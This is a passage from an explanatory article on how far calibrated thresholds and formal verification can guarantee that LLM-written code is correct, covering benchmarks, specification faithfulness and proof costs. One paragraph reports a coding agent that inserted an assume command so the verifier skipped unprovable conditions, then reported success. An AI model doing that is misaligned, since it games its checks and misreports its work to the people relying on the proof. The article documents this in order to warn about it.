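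Other methods guarantee something different. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeRefuser, which declines whole tasks that a model is unlikely to solve. It has the model write several programs and runs them on generated tests. It then declines the task if too few of the programs behave alike or, in another version, if their behaviour is too varied. CodeRefuser chose which tasks to decline with 26.5 percentage points higher precision, on average, than the best competing method.

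CodeRefuser limits the average chance that several attempts at a task all fail, but it counts this chance as zero for every task it declines. If it declined 80 of 100 tasks and failed on half of the other 20, the average would be only 10%. The theorem that Zhou and colleagues use limits only an average, although they describe the guarantee as applying to any individual task.

RisCoSet, a method from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), removes the uncertain parts of a program and returns the rest. It guarantees that, at a chosen average rate, the remaining code can be completed into a correct program. This could help a programmer who is willing to fill the gaps, but the guarantee is easy to meet by removing a lot of code. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how much code RisCoSet removes, which was up to 24.5% less than an earlier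 method removed at the same level of risk.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover one program or a new model

An average error rate can hide large differences between kinds of program. Suppose a method accepts 1,000 programs and 100 are wrong, which meets a target of 10%. Of these programs, 900 might do simple text processing, with 18 wrong, and 100 might handle dates, with 82 wrong. The guarantee holds, but an accepted date function has an 82% chance of being wrong. Calibrating separately for date functions would solve this problem, but it would require enough labelled date functions, and the new error rate would still be an average over them.

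The guarantee also depends on new programs coming from the same source as the calibration sample. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and the model is right 70% of the time. About 9% of the accepted programs are wrong. If users bring harder tasks and the model is right only 40% of the time, that share rises to 25%, even though the check's error rates haven't changed. If the tasks stay the same but a new model makes more convincing mistakes, so that the threshold accepts 50% of wrong programs, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rises from 9% to 19%. Li's results suggest that the second change is a real risk when a judge supplies the score.

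Kotte measured how often such guarantees fail under distribution shift, using tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Thresholds calibrated on one dataset missed the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases when they were used on another dataset where the model's error rate was above the target. Adjusting the threshold as new results came in didn't fix this, although it helped when the data changed gradually. A monitor that received the correct answer for every example certified none of the 16, so someone who keeps collecting labels can at least find out that a guarantee no longer holds.

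Zhou and colleagues report that their rules worked well when calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. Both datasets, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short Python tasks, so the result gives little evidence about whether rules calibrated on such tasks would work on patches in large projects. Their theorem doesn't cover either case.

Sampling until a program passes can also break the guarantee. In the Llama example, 16% of accepted programs are wrong with one attempt and 28% with unlimited attempts, so calibrating a threshold on first attempts would understate the risk. A team can avoid this by calibrating the whole procedure, including repeated attempts and revisions, and recalibrating whenever the model or the tasks change. Each recalibration needs a new set of programs that someone has reliably labelled right or wrong.

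## What would a guarantee require, and what would it still leave open?

Calibrated thresholds limit the average share of wrong programs among those a check accepts. Formal verification gives a guarantee about a particular program, on every input that the specification allows. It requires a specification written in logic and a proof that the program meets it. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows the rules of logic.

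### Proving the list program correct

Here is a specification for the list task, with positions counted from 0. For every non-empty list *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁ of whole numbers:

result = Σ *x*ᵢ, over every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1 such that *i* is even and *x*ᵢ is odd

This program should meet it:

```python
def total(values):
    result = 0
    for k in range(len(values)):
        if k % 2 == 0 and values[k] % 2 != 0:
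            result += values[k]
    return result
```

The proof relies on the claim that after *k* passes through the loop, `result` is the sum of the odd values at even positions among the first *k* values.

1. Before the first pass, *k* is 0 and `result` is 0, so the claim is true.
2. If the claim is true after *k* passes, the next pass adds *x*ₖ exactly when *k* is even and *x*ₖ is odd, so the claim is still true after *k* + 1 passes.
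3. The loop stops after *n* passes, and the claim is then the same as the specification.

These steps cover lists of every length, which no number of tests could do. The Java program that skips negative odd numbers fails at step 2 because it doesn't add a value such as −3. A verifier that models Java's 32-bit integers would reject even a repaired version, because the sum for [2147483647, 0, 1] is too large for 32 bits and becomes negative. The programmer would have to use a larger integer type or exclude such lists from the allowed inputs.

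Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can be very hard, so the user has to trust only the checker and not the language model that wrote the program and the proof. For this reason, proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq keep the part that checks proofs small. Other verifiers pass the work to an automatic solver, which finds many proofs by itself but is a larger program to trust.

In the formula for belief after a pass, *b* is zero for programs that violate the specification, if the checker works. But *a* can be far below 1. A failed proof may mean that the program is wrong, or only that nobody found a proof.

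Now suppose the person who writes the specification counts from 1. The formula then adds *x*ᵢ when *i* is odd instead of even. The correct program fails this specification, while the program that counts from 1 meets it on every list. The same three steps prove that it does, and the checker accepts the proof.

A specification can also leave something out. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets the sorting property that checks only the order of the output, as Amster, Baker and colleagues point out in *claimcheck* (2026). Their benchmark includes 182 faulty pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier accepts the code in every pair.

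### Guarantees against one kind of error

Some tools are designed to prove less. A type checker, which is part of the compiler for languages such as Java, shows that an operation never receives the wrong kind of value, such as text where it needs a number. The proof covers all inputs and takes seconds, and the programmer specifies only the types. Both list programs pass, since both take a list of whole numbers and return a whole number.

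A stronger partial guarantee is that a program never crashes in certain ways. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada that comes with a verifier. For a few components, such as the AES cipher, the verifier proved that the code computes the right function. For most of the others, including the network protocols, it proved only that the code never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a variable before setting it.

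Two serious faults passed every proof because the specifications didn't cover the faulty behaviour, but ordinary tests found them. In an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure connections, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program was used with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The other fault was in an encryption method with several security levels. The code was correct only for the lowest level, and tests using published values for the higher levels exposed the fault.

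The agent also reported success after inserting a command that makes the verifier assume some conditions the agent couldn't prove. A person noticed the command. Anyone who relies on an agent's proof has to look for such commands or use a tool that rejects them.

### What a full proof costs

Proofs take much less work with agents. Philipp compares six weeks of work by a junior developer with about six hours of supervising an agent on a similar component, and estimates that the agent reduced the effort by a factor of 20 to 40. This is a single comparison, and it concerns only the guarantee against run-time errors.

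A proof about a large system is still a major project. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system. The core of xv6 is 6,657 lines, and the proof is about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code. The work took 102 days, including the design of the proof method, and found 11 bugs in xv6. The agents wrote the proofs, while the researchers planned the work and helped design the intermediate specifications.

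The theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. It doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything, so a system that stayed silent forever would satisfy it. The researchers point out that anyone can rule this out by running xv6 and typing the command, which is an ordinary test. The theorem also doesn't cover leaks of data between programs, and it depends on a description of the processor. The project found a bug in that description too, although the description came from the organisation that maintains the processor standard.

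Agents can't yet complete such proofs reliably on their own. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 projects with fixed specifications and had them write both the code and the proofs. The best agent proved every specification in 27 projects but none in the hardest ones. The benchmark also accepts a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that the reference code is wrong. While building the benchmark, the researchers used such proofs to find several errors that human reviewers had missed.

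### How much does a proof add to a thorough bounded check?

A proof may change few verdicts if a bounded check already covers millions of well-chosen inputs. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) measured this on short programs, including some by three Claude models and others with planted bugs. Language models first translated each request into formal requirements. The tool then ran the code on many inputs, including the numbers in the request and the code, the values next to them, and the ends of the allowed range. For a shop's checkout function, it made 1,355,700 calls.

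For the proof, the tool translated the code into formulas and had a solver look for any input that violates a requirement. The results for eight tasks were:

| Bounded check | Attempted proof | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | 728 |
| Passed | Proved for all inputs | 1,517 |
| Passed | Proved up to a limited number of calls | 11 |
| Passed | Failed | 7 |

Each verdict covers one program and one formal version of one requirement. Of the 1,535 cases that passed the bounded check, 98.8% had a full proof, 11 were only partly proved, and seven failed. One of the seven was a program for hiding card numbers that accepted superscript digits, which the bounded check had never tried. Four of the 11 partly proved cases also fail on longer sequences of calls, one of them only at call 4,155.

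The bounded check was therefore wrong in at least 11 of 1,535 passes, or 0.7%. It did this well because the programs were small, the tool chose inputs where the rules change, and a formal requirement determined whether the program passed on each input. A typical set of generated tests has none of these advantages.

Formal requirements can also reveal a fault in the request before any code exists. The checkout request specified free shipping on orders of $50 or more and required that adding items never lower the total. With shipping, a $49.99 order costs $54.98, while a $50.00 order costs $50.00, so no program can obey both rules. All three models identified the conflict, worked around it in different ways and passed their own tests, which numbered between 134 and 745.

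The proofs did not expose an ambiguous phrase that all the models read the same way. One request described a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus on loads of $100 or more, and required an error "for a load that would take it over" the limit. Shashank takes this to mean the load without the bonus, which would allow a load of $495.01 onto an empty card. The code from all three models counted the bonus and rejected that load. Both models that independently wrote the formal requirements also counted the bonus, so the solver proved that the code met them. Counting the bonus is a sensible reading that avoids a conflict between the bonus and the limit, but only the person who wrote the request can say whether it is the right one.

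Shashank's remedy was to have another model formalise the reading that nobody had chosen. Wherever the versions differed, the tool would ask the user about a specific case instead of certifying the code. This removed all three false certificates for the gift card, but across ten tasks it also withheld 12 of 87 correct certificates. All the models came from one company, and Shashank designed the remedy after seeing the failure, so it still needs a test on new requests.

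### What a correct specification is worth

SWE-Proof, the source of the earlier audit of passing patches, is mainly a set of formal specifications for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's boundaries from a simplified outline. The specification requires a box that contains every point of the full outline, with at least one point on each of the box's sides. Without the second condition, an enormous box would also qualify.

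To build each specification, an agent used the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests. The reference solution had to satisfy the specification, and the original faulty code had to fail it. So did most mutants of the reference solution. Ma and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help and ran the hidden tests on its patches:

| What the agent had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved |
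|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own formal specification | 84.8% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 95.1% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The second and fourth figures are averages over three verification systems. A correct formal specification added about ten points. Knowing where to make the change accounts for about three of them.

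Much of the gain probably comes from information that the issue lacks. A fix proposed in one scikit-learn issue would limit a threshold to 1, but the hidden test requires infinity, so the specification has to include that value. English specifications with the same information but without the logic did at least as well on the hidden tests.

Ma and colleagues argue that a formal specification still has an advantage. With one, an average of 94.2% of attempts also ended in a completed proof and a matching patch. With the English specification, 80.0% of attempts remained after a search excluded those whose patch was found to differ from the reference on some input. The two measures aren't quite comparable, though, because the search also counts differences in behaviour that the specification leaves open.

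Writing its own specification did not help the agent, although it could usually complete the proofs. The average success rate was still 84.7% when success also required a proof against that specification. In a separate experiment, model auditors passed only 56% of the specifications that the agent had written from the issue and the code. About 43% failed because they left out part of what the issue required, by far the most common fault. They were usually correct about the functions they covered, but they covered too few.

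The results also varied between attempts. With one of the verification systems, the agent tried each issue four times. Its specification passed every time for 24% of the issues, never for 28%, and sometimes for the remaining 49%.

### Do models write specifications that match the request?

A specification written by a model can repeat the code's mistakes, as generated tests can. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the description of a programming-contest problem and a C program for it, without revealing whether the program was correct. The models wrote specifications, and a verifier tried to prove that each program met its specification. About a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that was faithful to the description.

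The verifier completed a proof for 277 of 1,500 attempts on correct programs (18.5%) and 185 of 2,709 attempts on wrong ones (6.8%). A completed proof multiplied the odds that a program was correct by only about 2.7. For GPT-5.5, the best model on this measure, the factor was 6.9. Farrag's model judges did far better without proofs, although on easier programs. In 111 of the 185 false acceptances, the specification described the program's faulty behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to rule that behaviour out. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning, so the same models could probably do better than these results show.

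The specifications that are easiest to prove can be the least informative. One problem described a shape that grows step by step and asked how many cells it has. A correct program used the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, so the proof was immediate and would have been just as easy if the formula had been wrong. When it was also given the description, it defined the count step by step, which is closer to the request, but the verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula matched this definition.

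Model-written specifications can also score low because the proofs are hard. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote Rocq specifications for HumanEval. A specification counted as good if a model could prove that it allows the right output in every positive test, and couldn't prove that it allows any of ten wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the tasks. But even with specifications written by experts, it could complete the proofs for the positive tests on only 30%. Many of the models' other attempts failed because of invalid Rocq syntax. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, and the results are weak evidence of how often they misunderstood a task.

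### Tests inside the proof

Ma and colleagues name three places where SWE-Proof's guarantee depends on something other than proof. One is the match between the intent and the specification, which no procedure can prove because the intent isn't written in logic.

The proof also depends on code that the patch calls but doesn't change. Verifying all of that code would take too long, so the specification states assumptions about it, called axioms. For example, one Django fix calls a function that deletes database rows. The axiom for this function includes the condition that it never returns a negative number of deleted rows. If an axiom is false, the program can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

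Ma and colleagues test the axioms by fuzzing the real functions. An agent chooses some of the inputs, and one violation is enough to reject an axiom. Across SWE-Proof and its extension to SWE-bench Pro, they recorded 25.7 million observations of these functions. More expressive verification languages need fewer axioms. For the 500 issues, the specifications for one Python verifier contain 264 axioms, while those in Lean contain only 3, because Lean can usually define the function in full.

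The last gap is that the proof covers a version of the program written for the verifier, while the project runs a Python patch. To check that the reference versions match, Ma and colleagues run both on at least 100,000 generated inputs. If 100,000 random inputs showed no difference, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the two versions differ on less than 0.003% of inputs of that kind. For Lean, the comparison uses a Python translation written by an agent, which they consider the weakest link. When the agent under test writes a new patch, three model auditors decide whether it matches the verified version.

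FCP has a similar weak point and remedy. Its proofs are about formulas translated from the code, so it first compares the formulas with the code on every input from the bounded check and stops if any result differs. In both systems, probabilistic checks support the assumptions the proof depends on.

### Checking the specification against the intent

One way to check a specification is to translate it back into ordinary language. In Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, one model describes the specification without seeing the request, and another compares the description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification required the result to equal everything except the last element. The plain description made the mistake obvious.

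On the Dafny specifications, claimcheck accepted 5.5% of those that didn't match the request and rejected 8.3% of those that did. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds of a match by about 17, which is useful evidence but not a guarantee. A single model that saw the request and the specification together did worse in the main tests. When claimcheck's judge also saw the specification, claimcheck's advantage over the single model almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

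People can review specifications too, but this isn't always less work than reviewing code. SWE-Proof's specifications for the Python verifier average about 29 lines of conditions for 21 lines of program. The effort is more worthwhile if the program changes often, since the same specification can apply to every later version.

Concrete examples are easier to review, and the user can try them on a specification before anyone writes a program or a proof. But each example checks the specification on only one input. A specification that counts positions from 0 and leaves out negative odd values still gives 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1], and a Java program that skips those values would have a valid proof against that specification.
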